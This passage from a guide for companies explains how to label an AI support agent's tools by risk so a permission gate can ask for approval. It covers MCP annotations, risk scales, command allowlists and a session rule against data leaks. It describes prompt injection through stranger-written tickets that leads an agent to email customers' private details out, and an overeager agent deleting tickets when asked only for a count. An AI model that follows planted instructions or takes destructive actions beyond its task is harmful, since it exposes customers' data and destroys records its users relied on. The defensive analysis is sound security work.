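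Language models can do some of the reading. In the study by Yao and colleagues, two models from different companies examined 366 tools and agreed on whether 89% of them were destructive. Two people then judged 60 of the tools and were sure about 56. They agreed with the models' final label on 51 of those 56. In the other five cases, the models had labelled an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, which would cause false alarms. But the models had classed only 12 of the 60 tools as harmless, so the test is weak evidence about how often they miss a destructive one.

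Source code can't show which access controls are enforced at run time or how a particular deployment is configured, as *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out in its survey of earlier research. For example, the code of `run_report` shows that the tool passes every query to the database unchanged, but not what the database will allow.

### Listing the credentials

The reviewer should check the account's permissions in the database itself, because a comment in a settings file that calls the account "reporting only" may be out of date.

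Some permissions come from where a tool runs. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a server on a user's own machine typically has all of that user's file permissions. Approving a call doesn't limit which files the server can open. Of 4,806 servers that the researchers sorted by purpose, 787 (16.4%) could work with files although their main purpose was something else. This can be legitimate, since a server that stores an agent's notes has to keep them somewhere. But the entry for any local tool should list access to the user's files unless a sandbox blocks it.

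A list of credentials may include permissions that the tool's code never uses, so the reviewer also needs the code. The list may also omit credentials that the tool finds while running, such as the stored token in the PocketOS deletion.

### Running the tool in a test environment

To test a tool, the reviewer needs a copy of the system with invented data, an account with the same permissions as the real one, and a log of outgoing traffic. The reviewer records the state of the copy, calls the tool and checks what changed. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that could support such tests. Each server runs in a container, and a logger records the server's requests to outside services.

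Running a tool can reveal behaviour that a code scan misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compares the two methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Running them raised their risk scores by an average of 36.2 points, and one score went from 0 to 60.7. The set included no harmless servers, so the comparison can't show whether running a tool also causes more false alarms.

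Many servers are hard to run. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried 91 repositories and completed a basic scan of 35. Most of the others failed to build or start. The researchers then made further calls to the servers that worked, and compared the network use they observed with what they had expected from the tools' names and descriptions.

| | Network use observed | No network use observed |
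|---|---|---|
| Network use expected | 5 servers | 14 servers |
| No network use expected | 4 servers | 10 servers |

The four servers in the bottom left are the best argument for test runs. One had a desktop configuration tool that tried to contact an outside host, although nothing in its metadata suggested network use. The 14 servers in the top right show how much a test can miss. Their tools may need particular arguments, passwords or services before they use the network, so a test that detects no network use doesn't rule it out.

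The choice of calls therefore matters. For safety, Tan and colleagues' program skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest side effects. "Run" is one of its warning words, so it would probably never call `run_report`. A reviewer working in a disposable copy can instead try the most harmful arguments that the schema accepts.

### Remote tools whose code nobody outside can read

In a July 2026 snapshot of the official registry, Trofimov and Novikov found that 9,234 of 18,688 servers offered a remote endpoint, an address for reaching a server that runs on someone else's machine. Some of these servers also have public code, but a customer usually can't confirm that the operator runs that version. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues counted 3,007 of 18,770 servers (16%) with a remote endpoint and neither a downloadable package nor a link to source code.

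The company can't carry out step 2 for such a tool and can complete only part of step 3. It knows what its own access token permits, but not what the operator's credentials permit. It does know from the start that every call sends its arguments to the operator. If those arguments can contain private data, the tool can send private data out, regardless of its description.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish what must be true of every program that fits a description from what is true of at least one. This is useful when only a tool's description is available. Every program that fits "deletes a ticket" changes data, so that description is enough to label the tool risky. But some programs that fit "searches tickets" only search, while others also keep or forward each query. A description alone can therefore justify labelling a tool risky, but not labelling it safe.

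This reasoning worked well for finding tools that could expose the model to prompt injection, which was the researchers' aim. Using only names, descriptions and schemas, their program identified 94 of 95 confirmed cases among 177 tools. A tool that fetches web pages must pass outside text to the model, so its purpose reveals the risk, but an undeclared write can't be inferred this way. The method also assumes that descriptions are truthful, which the two large studies give reason to doubt.

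A test run is still possible if the operator offers test accounts. The reviewer can call the tool and then check the account another way, such as through the operator's website. This shows changes to the account, but not copies of data that the operator keeps or passes on. The operator can also change the code after the test without telling anyone.

### Recording what is known about `run_report`

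Trofimov and Novikov argue that tools and hosts need a shared record that keeps established, assumed and unknown properties apart, because acting on an assumption can itself cause a failure. The same distinction works for an inventory. The entry for `run_report` might look like this:

| Evidence | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | It only reads data | Assumed, and later disproved |
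| Input schema | It accepts any text as a query | Established |
| Code | It passes the query to the database unchanged | Established |
| Credentials | Its account can read and write every table | Established |
| Test run on a copy | A count changes nothing, but a deletion removes rows | Established |
| None yet | Whether other programs act on changes to the tables | Unknown |

The reviewer can tell from the credentials that `run_report` can write. The code shows only that the tool itself won't block a deletion, and with a read-only account the same code couldn't delete anything. The test run confirms the finding only because the reviewer tried a deletion. Testing only the supervisor's weekly count would have changed nothing, and the wrong label would have seemed correct.

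The unknown in the last row doesn't affect this tool's label, because it is already known to be risky. For a tool that otherwise looks harmless, an unknown that could hide a write, a payment or an outward transfer is a reason to withhold the "safe" label until somebody resolves it.

Each entry also needs a date and the tool version the reviewer examined. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) includes 9,273 past versions of 515 servers, or about 18 per server, and any new version can add an operation that writes data. The company should date the credentials separately, because an administrator can grant write permission to a read-only account without changing the tool's code.

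## Choosing the risk classes

Once the company knows what its tools can do, it has to choose risk classes for them. A class is useful only if the permission gate treats it differently from the others. If the gate handles approval the same way for "medium" and "high" tools, the two are effectively one class, and staff waste any time they spend deciding between them.

The Model Context Protocol project suggests the same test for new annotations. Anyone who proposes one should be able to name something a host would do differently because of it. If they can't, the annotation probably doesn't belong in the protocol.

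### Four schemes

The simplest scheme has two classes, safe and risky. It passes the test because the gate runs safe tools and checks risky ones. But a labeller can't tell from the words "safe" and "risky" whether to count privacy, cost or permanence, and the finished label doesn't record why a tool is risky.

MCP has four yes-or-no fields instead, each with a default that applies if the developer leaves it out.

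| Field | Question | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | If the tool makes changes, can they destroy something, or do they only add? | true | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | false | Retry after a failure if true |
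| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside entities, or only with a closed system? | true | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

A host that follows the worst-case defaults treats an unannotated tool as one that may destroy data and reach outside the system. How servers fill in the fields is a separate problem.

The "read-only" and "destructive" fields leave out tools that only add things, so a host that automatically approves read-only tools and asks for approval before running destructive ones has no rule for them. The project advises developers to set `destructiveHint` to false for additive operations. Taken literally, this advice covers a refund, which adds a payment, and an email, which adds a message. A host that asks only about destructive tools would run both without asking.

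The third scheme is a single scale. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, grade each tool from 1 to 5:

- L1, safe: the tool only reads, without side effects or sensitive access.
- L2, low: it takes minor reversible actions or reads personal data that isn't sensitive.
- L3, medium: it reads sensitive data or makes lasting changes.
- L4, high: it takes irreversible actions, or has security controls or system-level permissions.
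- L5, critical: it could cause large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe privacy loss.

The researchers built the scale to decide which tools an agent should see for a task, which happens before any permission gate. Their program ranks tools by relevance and subtracts a penalty that grows with predicted risk, so every level can affect the ranking. An optional filter, which works more like a gate, then normally admits at most one tool of L3 or above to the final list. The filter treats L1 and L2 alike, and L3, L4 and L5 alike, so a company that copied only the filter would need two classes.

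The fourth scheme describes a tool by several attributes. In Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, each tool has five labels:

- Object: what the tool acts on, which can be local, external (such as a web service) or physical (such as a door lock).
- Action: read, write or execute. "Execute" includes sending messages and making payments.
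- Sensitivity: how much harm the operation could do, rated low, moderate or high.
- Privacy: whether the tool returns general or personal information.
- Integrity: whether its output is trusted or "unfiltered", meaning that it may contain planted instructions.

Their gate checks these labels against written policies. One policy blocks write and execute tools of moderate or high sensitivity once the agent has taken in unfiltered content from an external tool. Another stops the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

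The five attributes allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 labels, but the four policies in the study sort them into only ten groups, not counting rules that name the email tool directly. The policies treat "write" the same as "execute", and "local" the same as "physical". A labeller who hesitates between "write" and "execute" can therefore pick either without changing the result, though the choice would matter under a policy that distinguished them.

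### Why a read-only tool may not be safe

A read-only tool can expose private data. `read_customer` changes nothing, but it puts a customer's address into the conversation, and the agent may then repeat it to someone who isn't entitled to see it. That reply doesn't pass through the gate, because it isn't a tool call.

Reading can also expose the agent to prompt injection. `search_tickets` reveals little, but strangers write the tickets, and OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that prompt injection may aim to extract private data. The search itself does no damage, but it makes the agent's later calls less trustworthy.

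Both problems can be common among read-only tools. Ji and colleagues published human labels for tools they took from InjecAgent, a collection of test tasks for agents. Of the 46 tools labelled read-only, 35 had high sensitivity, 38 returned unfiltered output, and none combined low sensitivity with trusted output. The proportions would probably be lower in an ordinary workplace, because InjecAgent exists to test prompt injection and data theft, and many of its tools read bank accounts, medical records or private messages.

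The definition of a risk class can leave out the risk of reading private data. The study's written criteria define high sensitivity as possible irreversible harm, financial loss or danger to the user. The instructions given to the labelling model also include reading a user's private data. A labeller who had only the written criteria could reasonably give `read_customer` a lower rating.

### Four questions that need separate answers

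The differences between the schemes concern four questions about a tool: whether the company can undo the tool's actions, how sensitive the data it reveals is, whether it can send anything outside the company, and what authority it uses or grants.

The answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the others. `read_customer` changes nothing, but it returns private data. `send_email` reads no customer records, but nobody can recall a delivered message. Authority is the easiest to overlook. One tool in the InjecAgent set turns off two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity required at login. The tool returns no private data, and turning the second check back on may take seconds, but until then a stolen password is enough to get into the account. Ji and colleagues rated this tool's sensitivity as high.

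Different risks also need different remedies. A company that sees a label of "high" knows it should do something, but not whether backups, masking, network limits or narrower credentials would help.

None of the published schemes has a separate field for each question. MCP has fields for destructive changes and outside contact, but none for data sensitivity or authority. The five-level scale combines scope, reversibility and data sensitivity into one number. The five-attribute scheme labels privacy separately, but its sensitivity attribute covers irreversible harm, money and physical safety together, and no attribute records which credentials a tool uses.

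If a company has to reduce the four answers to one class, it should use the highest score, not the average. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 3, it gives `read_customer` 0 for reversibility, 3 for data sensitivity, 0 for outward reach and 1 for authority. The average of 1 makes the tool look harmless, while the highest score of 3 shows the privacy risk.

### The eight tools under each scheme

The table below labels the support agent's tools by what they can actually do, so any remaining false safe comes from the scheme, not from a mistake about the tool. Depending on the scheme, the gate runs a call automatically if the tool is "safe", read-only under MCP, below L3, or both "read" and "low sensitivity".

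| Tool | Two classes | MCP fields | Five levels | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` | safe | read-only, open | L1 | read, low, general, unfiltered |
| `read_customer` | risky | read-only, open: FALSE SAFE | L2: FALSE SAFE, or L3 | read, high, personal, unfiltered |
| `run_report` | risky | destructive, not repeatable, open | L4 | write, high, personal, unfiltered |
| `update_ticket` | risky | destructive, repeatable, closed | L3 | write, moderate, general, trusted |
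| `issue_refund` | risky | additive, not repeatable, open* | L4 | execute, high, general, trusted |
| `send_email` | risky | additive, not repeatable, open* | L4 | execute, moderate, general, trusted |
| `export_file` | risky | additive, not repeatable, open* | L4 | write, high, general, trusted |
| `run_command` | risky | destructive, not repeatable, open | L5 | execute, high, personal, unfiltered |

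\* Also a false safe if the host asks only about destructive tools.

"Open" means that `openWorldHint` is true, "closed" means that it is false, and "repeatable" means that `idempotentHint` is true. The attributes column leaves out the object, which is external for every tool except `run_command`.

Two classes produce no false safes, but seven of the eight tools have to wait for approval. The MCP fields produce one false safe, `read_customer`, because none of them records whether a tool returns private data. On the five-level scale, the label for `read_customer` depends on whether the labeller considers names and addresses sensitive. If not, the tool is labelled L2 and runs without approval.

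Every scheme lets `search_tickets` run without approval, which is reasonable for the search itself. Only MCP's open-world field and the integrity attribute can record that its output may contain planted instructions. A developer might still set the open-world field incorrectly by treating the company's own ticket system as closed and forgetting that outsiders can write tickets.

The attributes avoid false safes here partly because the table is based on a strict gate, but the gate that Ji and colleagues tested allows any call that matches no policy. Their policies would have let `run_report` delete the tickets despite its correct labels, because no outside content came before the deletion when the supervisor asked for a count without duplicates. The researchers assume that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile input prompts it, which leaves out the overeager agent.

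The study's policies can also be too strict for this company. After `search_tickets` returns unfiltered text, the first policy blocks `update_ticket`, so the agent couldn't read a complaint and then close it. Relabelling the tickets as trusted would let the agent do this, but would remove the protection against instructions planted in them. The study had two such false alarms, in which the gate blocked a legitimate health record or appointment because the agent had consulted Wikipedia first.

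### How well labellers agree

To work in practice, a scheme also has to lead different people (or models) to give the same tool the same label. Li and colleagues had three language-model systems, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen, grade 6,108 tools from their names and descriptions. The researchers kept the grade if all three agreed, took the median if the highest and lowest grades were one level apart, and reviewed the tool themselves if the gap was larger.

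| | UltraTool (2,032 tools) | Seal-Tools (4,076 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 45.7% | 84.4% |
| One level apart | 37.7% | 4.8% |
| Two or more levels apart | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.523 | 0.856 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the lower score to UltraTool's more varied tools and more abstract descriptions.

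An expert in agents then graded 150 randomly chosen tools without seeing the final labels. The expert's grade matched the final label for 60% of the tools and was within one level for 77.3%, which leaves 34 tools with a gap of two levels or more. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.362 even when weighted to penalize large gaps more than small ones.

The larger gaps mainly involved tools whose descriptions left it unclear what personal, financial or health data they could reach. The person chose the more cautious level for these tools, so the released labels erred towards false safes when measured against the person's ratings. Most of those errors would matter to a gate that checks everything from L3 upwards, because 94% of all the tools had a final label of L1 or L2, and moving such a tool up two levels puts it at L3 or above.

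This check measures agreement, not accuracy, and relies on one person who, like the models, had no code to examine. It still shows why agreement between models is weak evidence that a label is right. All three graded the same short descriptions, so a missing detail could mislead them in the same way.

Ji and colleagues ran a smaller test in which OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators separately labelled 80 tools. Both received a description of each tool's function, inputs and outputs.

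| Attribute | Cohen's kappa | Number of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.000 | 0 |
| Integrity | 0.922 | 3 |
| Action | 0.888 | 5 |
| Privacy | 0.872 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | 0.767 | 6 |

These disagreement counts come from comparing the published labels. For sensitivity, the model and the people agreed on about 92% of tools, but most tools were rated "high", so random labels in the same proportions would already agree about 67% of the time. Kappa is the part of the remaining gap that the labellers closed:

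(0.924 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) = 0.767.

The overall kappa was 0.946, higher than the kappa for any single attribute except object. It is a poor measure of agreement on the weakest label because it pools easy questions, such as "local or external?", with the harder judgement about sensitivity.

In five of the six disagreements about sensitivity, the model was stricter than the people, which at worst causes false alarms. In the sixth, the people labelled a tool that opens web pages "execute" and "moderate", while the model labelled it "read" and "low". With the model's labels, the first policy would no longer block the tool after the agent had read outside content. The researchers single out this case because opening a page can help a phishing attack.

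The two studies used different tools, scales and measures, so their scores don't show that one scheme is more reliable. The wording of the instructions probably explains why the errors ran in opposite directions. Ji and colleagues told the model to count reading private data as high sensitivity and to be cautious about calling output trusted. Li and colleagues asked their models to consider data sensitivity, but didn't specify which personal data was sensitive enough for L3. Neither study tested this explanation, but it is easy to add a rule for doubtful cases to the class definitions, such as "if the description doesn't specify which customer data the tool returns, assume it returns all of it".

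### What official guidance recommends

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives the most direct official advice. It tells developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on read or write access, reversibility, the account permissions required and financial impact. The rating should trigger an action, such as a pause for checks before a high-risk tool runs or a referral to a person. At least the high rating passes the test for a useful class, but the guide doesn't specify how medium should differ from low.

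The four listed factors don't include data sensitivity or outward reach. A developer who used only those four could rate `read_customer` low-risk, because it is read-only and moves no money. The factors are given as examples, so adding the missing two is consistent with the advice.

OpenAI also recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as making payments, cancelling orders and issuing large refunds, until confidence in the agent has grown. Greater confidence doesn't reduce the harm one bad call can do, so a company that later relaxes the check on `issue_refund` should keep the tool's rating and change how the gate treats that rating. The company also has to make sure the check finishes before the refund is issued, because safety checks in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents run alongside the agent by default and can finish after it has acted.

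OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Microsoft's summary, it lists ten ways in which agents fail. The second is the misuse of legitimate tools, for example through unsafe chaining or ambiguous instructions. These failures are useful for testing a set of labels, but they aren't risk classes for tools. A correctly labelled `send_email` can still be part of an unsafe chain.

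Ji and colleagues adapted their three sensitivity levels for agents' tools from FIPS 199, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for categorizing information systems. NIST didn't make this adaptation, so a company that uses these levels can't present them as NIST's advice on agents.

### Few classes or many?

The best argument for few classes is that people can apply them consistently. Four of the five disagreements about "action" in the study by Ji and colleagues were between "write" and "execute". Merging the two would have removed those disagreements without changing any decision under the study's policies. With fewer classes, people also have fewer kinds of prompt to learn and fewer boundaries to argue about when they classify a new tool.

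But using few classes doesn't necessarily reduce the number of prompts. Suppose the support agent handles 100 conversations a day, reads a customer's record once in each and issues ten refunds. If `read_customer` and `issue_refund` are both "risky", staff get 110 prompts, and only ten are about money. They may soon approve all of them without reading. If the company labels `read_customer` safe to avoid this, it creates a false safe.

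A coarse limit can also hinder legitimate work. Li and colleagues looked at UltraTool requests that needed a tool of L3 or above. At least one such tool appeared among the top five results in 48.9% of cases without their filter and 39.7% with it. The filter reduced the number of risky tools shown, as intended, but it couldn't distinguish needed risky tools from unnecessary ones. A gate with only two classes has the same limitation.

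More detailed labels can support more precise rules. In AgentDojo's simulated attacks, an agent without defences carried out the attacker's goal 39% of the time, and the gate designed by Ji and colleagues reduced this to zero. But they started from labels that people had checked and corrected, so the result doesn't show how well the gate works if some labels are wrong. Each added attribute can also be wrong, and has to be kept up to date as the tool changes.

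The company can get most of both benefits by recording several facts and giving the gate only a few actions. Each inventory entry would answer the four questions and add whether the tool returns text written by outsiders. Most of these questions have factual answers, which are easier to agree on than an overall grade. A fixed rule would then turn the answers into one of three actions:

1. Run the call.
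2. Run the call, but apply stricter checks to what the agent does next.
3. Ask for approval first.

`search_tickets` would get the second action because of who writes the tickets. `read_customer` would also get the second action if the person using the agent is allowed to see customers' details. The other six tools would need approval, although `update_ticket` could move to the first action if the ticket system keeps every earlier version and the company has tested restoring one. If an answer is unknown, the rule should use the worst possible answer.

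This takes more work than writing "safe" or "risky" beside each tool's name, and the second action can be no more reliable than the later checks. But anyone who disputes a label can point to the answer they think is wrong. For `run_report`, that would have been the answer about whether the tool can change data.

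## Labelling by arguments and by combination of tools

A single label for a whole tool can be wrong even if the company has recorded every fact about it correctly. Some tools are harmless with one set of arguments and destructive with another. Others are harmless alone but expose private data when the agent can also use certain other tools.

### When the arguments decide the risk

`run_report` can count tickets or delete them. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), an addition to MCP proposed by Sam Morrow, who works at GitHub, describes a simpler case. A file manager called `manage_files` reads or deletes files depending on its `action` argument. Its server can annotate the tool only once, for all calls, so an honest developer has to mark it as destructive. A host that follows the annotation then asks for approval every time the agent reads a file. Models may also avoid a tool marked destructive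 when they only need to read.

Arguments can also change how private the data is. SamMorrowDrums wanted users of GitHub's own server to read public code without granting any permission, and to grant one only when they opened private code. But each tool could have only one permission requirement, so the server had to request access to everything from the start. In the support agent, one tool issues both $5 and $5,000 refunds, and another sends emails to both colleagues and strangers.

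The simplest remedy is to label a tool by its worst use. This prevents sensitive tools from being labelled safe, but it also means that harmless calls need approval. Suppose `run_report` receives 200 counting queries and one deletion a week. If the company labels it risky, 200 of the 201 approval prompts are unnecessary.

The company could instead split the tool. `count_tickets` would take a date range and a status, use a read-only account and run automatically, while `change_records` would need approval. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy recommends one tool per action for this reason, though it requires a few more tool definitions. The tools' code has to differ as well as their names, because a `count_tickets` that still passed any text to the database would work the same way as `run_report`. Splitting wouldn't work for `run_command`, because nobody can write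 a separate tool for every possible command.

A third option is for the host to parse the arguments and label each call. This is easy for `manage_files`, where the host can run the call if `action` is "read" and ask for approval otherwise. The rule should list the harmless values, because a list of harmful ones will miss any that the developer adds later. Free text, such as a database query, is harder to judge. The host needs a parser that understands the query language, and even a correct parse may not reveal the whole effect, because the query can trigger functions and rules stored in the database. Parsing can therefore reduce the number of approval prompts, but the account's permissions should still limit what a misjudged query can do.

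The last option is to ask the server, which is what SEP-1862 proposes.

### Asking the server for a label

Under the proposal, a host could send a new kind of request, `tools/resolve`, before it runs a call:

1. The model proposes a call to `manage_files` with the action "read".
2. The host sends the tool's name and these arguments to the server. Nothing runs yet.
3. The server returns the tool's definition with annotations for this particular call, in this case read-only and not destructive.
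4. The gate acts on those annotations. If it allows the call, the host sends it in the usual way.

The ordinary annotations would remain as a fallback and describe the worst case. A host could skip the extra request if it wasn't going to ask the user anyway.

In the original version, the server returned only annotations. A reviewer was concerned that MCP would accumulate separate checks for a single call, so SamMorrowDrums changed the reply to a full tool definition, which could later include the call's cost or the permissions it needs. The full definition repeats the input schema, and another reviewer asked what a host should do if the returned schema differs from the one the model used to write its arguments.

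For `run_report`, the server would still have to work out what a query does. Its developer knows the database better than the host's developer does, but has to interpret the same free text. As gyorgy points out, a server that gives false annotations in its list of tools can give them just as easily in reply to `tools/resolve`. The label also applies only to the arguments in the request, so the host has to forward exactly those arguments and ask again if the model changes them.

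| Remedy | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label by worst use | Tools that the agent rarely calls | Needless prompts for harmless calls |
| Split the tool | Tools with a few known actions | Somebody has to rewrite the tool |
| Parse the arguments | Fields with fixed values, or well-known commands | The text may not reveal the full effect |
| Ask the server | Tools whose developer can judge each call | Not yet part of MCP, and relies on the server |

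Most calls to `run_report` are counts that fit a fixed form, so the company should split those off into a separate tool, `count_tickets`. If that tool cannot delete anything, nobody has to trust a parser or a server's answer to rule out a deletion.

### How a command allowlist works

Shell commands are the hardest case, because coding agents issue so many of them and each is free text. The program safe-chains automatically approves commands it recognizes, to reduce the number of approval prompts. It uses fixed rules with no language model, and it can run as a check before each command in Claude Code.

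safe-chains' *How It Works* describes an allowlist of more than 420 commands. The program checks a command in four steps:

1. It splits a compound command into its parts, including any commands inside loops and conditions.
2. It looks up each part in the allowlist. More than 110 commands, such as `ls`, which lists files, pass with any arguments.
3. For more than 300 others, it also checks the subcommand and options. For example, `git log`, which shows a project's history, passes, but `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared copy, does not.
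4. It approves the whole command only if every part passes. Otherwise the user gets the normal prompt.

A command missing from the allowlist causes a false alarm. A list of forbidden commands would be more dangerous, because any command its developers forgot would run unchecked. With an allowlist, a sensitive command is labelled safe only through an error, such as a wrong entry or a fault in the parser. The developers run automated tests to confirm, among other things, that every listed command rejects unknown options. These tests can show that the program follows its list, but not that the list is right about what each command does.

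safe-chains' *Security* is frank about what the program can't prevent. Commands that only read can still read passwords and keys, whose contents then go to the company that provides the model, so the developers recommend a separate block on the folders that hold them. MCP's read-only field has the same weakness. The program also doesn't block unrecognized commands, which a tired user may still approve. If the user has already written a broad allow rule in Claude Code, safe-chains accepts any command that matches it without examining what the command contains. The developers therefore recommend removing most existing rules, much as Claude Code's auto mode sets the broadest ones aside. Finally, the program isn't a sandbox, so it places no limits on a command once it runs.

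The meaning of "safe" can also change between versions. According to the documentation for safe-chains version 0.133.0, a command could send its output only to a null device, which discards it. According to the security page for version 0.133.2, a command could also write output to other files, at a level called "safe-write". That page still describes the approved commands as "verifiably read-only", whereas the documentation for version 0.197.0 describes them more broadly as commands the program can verify as safe. A company that adopted the program to approve only reads should check which level it has set, and check again after each update.

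An allowlist of this kind also depends on commands doing what their names suggest, which no parser can confirm. Options can turn a command that reads into one that writes. Configuration files and environment variables can change a command's effect without changing its text. safe-chains classifies a command by its path, arguments and options, and doesn't inspect the program that will run. An entry in the list therefore describes what a command does on a normally configured machine, so the agent shouldn't be able to change that configuration through calls that run automatically.

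Salesforce lets users of its coding assistant write their own allowlist and recommends exact matching, in which a command runs automatically only if it is identical to one on the list. This excludes unexpected options but requires a prompt for every small variation. It also still assumes that identical commands have the same effect, although the effect can differ on a differently configured machine.

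A sandbox avoids the problem because it limits what a command can reach, whatever the command is called. Claude Code's documentation describes a mode in which commands run in a sandbox without approval, and those that can't run there go through the ordinary permission check. `run_command` could work the same way, with a short allowlist for commands that have to run outside the sandbox.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

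Judging each call by its arguments still leaves out what the agent did earlier. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate outwardly in a way that could carry data to an attacker.

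A language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in the content it reads. An agent that can read strangers' content, access private data and send data out may therefore follow a stranger's instructions to leak the private data. Each step can be an ordinary, correctly described use of a tool.

In the support agent, `read_customer` returns private data, `search_tickets` returns text written by strangers, and `send_email` sends messages outside the company. Suppose the company wants fewer approval prompts and considers each tool separately. It labels `read_customer` safe because staff are allowed to see customers' details, and `search_tickets` safe because searching changes nothing. It also relaxes the label on `send_email` because most emails are routine replies.

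| Tools that run automatically | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| `search_tickets` and `read_customer` | A planted instruction could mislead the agent, but the agent has no tool for sending the data out |
| `search_tickets` and `send_email` | A stranger could cause unwanted emails, but the agent couldn't look up customer records for them |
| `read_customer` and `send_email` | The agent could email details to the wrong person by mistake |
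| All three | A stranger could have another customer's details sent to them |

Relaxing the last label creates the worst row of the table. The reasons given for the other two labels haven't changed, but they no longer justify the result. The Model Context Protocol project makes the same point about an email search tool, whose risk depends on what other tools the agent has. Since users often combine tools from several servers, the project treats this risk as a property of the whole session. The developer of one server can't assess it because they don't know which other servers the user will connect.

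The table also simplifies `read_customer`. Customers type their own names and addresses, so that tool may return a little untrusted text. If so, `read_customer` and `send_email` together have all three capabilities, even without `search_tickets`. Outward communication also includes more than email. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, and even a link that the agent offers for the user to click. A tool labelled "fetches a page" can therefore belong in this category even though its purpose is to read.

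Labelling every combination by hand would be impractical. Eight tools form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and each new tool adds more. It is easier to record three yes-or-no answers for each tool, 24 in all, and have the gate compute the label for each combination from them.

### A rule for the whole session

The gate can do this by keeping a record of what the agent has read. Let *K* be the set of kinds of content read so far in the session, where the possible kinds are "private" and "untrusted". Let *R*(*t*) be the kinds that tool *t* can return. The rule has three parts:

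1. At the start of a session, *K* is empty.
2. Before a call to an outward tool *t*, ask for approval if *K* ∪ *R*(*t*) contains both kinds.
3. After any call to a tool *t*, add *R*(*t*) to *K*. Never remove anything during the session.

Suppose a staff member asks the agent to answer a complaint. The agent calls `search_tickets`, which adds "untrusted" to *K*, and then `read_customer`, which adds "private". Both calls run without approval. When the agent proposes `send_email`, *K* contains both kinds, so the gate asks for approval. The result would be the same if the agent had called `read_customer` first. Including *R*(*t*) in part 2 matters for a tool such as `run_command`, which may be able to read private files, fetch outside text and send data in a single call.

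The host has to keep this record. The Model Context Protocol has no session of its own, and its July release made it stateless (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a server doesn't have to keep track of earlier requests on a connection. In any case, the ticket server has no information about what the email server's tools can do.

The host also has to decide when a session ends. Clearing *K* is reasonable when a new conversation contains nothing from the old one. But if the agent keeps notes or a memory, text it read on Monday can still influence it on Tuesday, so the host has to save *K* with the notes or memory.

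The rule guards only against leaks. A planted instruction to issue a refund or delete a ticket can work without private data or outward communication, so the refund and deletion tools need their own labels or a stricter session rule. Ji and colleagues tested a policy that was stricter in this way, so it would also have stopped the support agent from closing a complaint it had read.

### What the rule costs

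The number of extra prompts depends on how often the agent has read both kinds of content before it sends something. Suppose the support agent handles 100 conversations a day and looks up a customer in each. Sixty conversations end with an email, and in 48 of those the agent has also searched the tickets.

| Treatment of `send_email` | Prompts per day |
|---|---|
| Labelled safe, no session rule | 0 |
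| Labelled safe, with the session rule | 48 |
| The same, with customers' own details counted as untrusted | 60 |
| Labelled risky | 60 |

For this agent, the rule saves at most 12 prompts a day compared with labelling `send_email` risky, because nearly everything the agent does involves both customers and strangers. An internal agent that read outside text in only 3 of its 60 emailing sessions would produce no more than 3 prompts. The rule is therefore most useful for agents that only occasionally read untrusted content. For other agents, it has much the same effect as labelling the outward tools risky, but is more complicated.

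Approval prompts may be of little use, since the people in Anthropic's test missed most of the dangerous commands. They would be more useful if they displayed the recipient prominently and showed what had triggered them, for example "this email follows a customer lookup and a ticket written by a stranger".

The company can avoid most of these prompts by removing one of the capabilities. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, argues that this is the only reliable solution and that outward communication is usually the easiest capability to restrict without making the agent much less useful. He approves of OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests by fixed rules. The mode doesn't stop the model from reading planted instructions, and OpenAI's security chief acknowledges that it reduces functionality somewhat.

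In the support agent, the company could change `send_email` to take a ticket number as an argument instead of an address. The server would look up the customer on that ticket and write only to them. A stranger could then receive a reply to their own ticket, but might still persuade the agent to include another customer's details. To prevent that, the host could fix the ticket number at the start of the conversation and let `read_customer` return only the customer on that ticket. Most replies could then go out without approval. Staff who need to compare two customers would have to use another tool that requires approval.

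A restriction on where `send_email` can send messages applies regardless of how an attacker words the planted instructions. Some developers would still say such restrictions are becoming unnecessary because models now resist these instructions. The best evidence for this is an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Willison finds this encouraging but wants more independent confirmation. The 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios, so they are less informative than 720 different attacks would be. An attacker can also keep rewording a failed attack, which is why Willison considers even stopping 99% of attacks inadequate for security.

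### Proposed fields for trust and sensitivity

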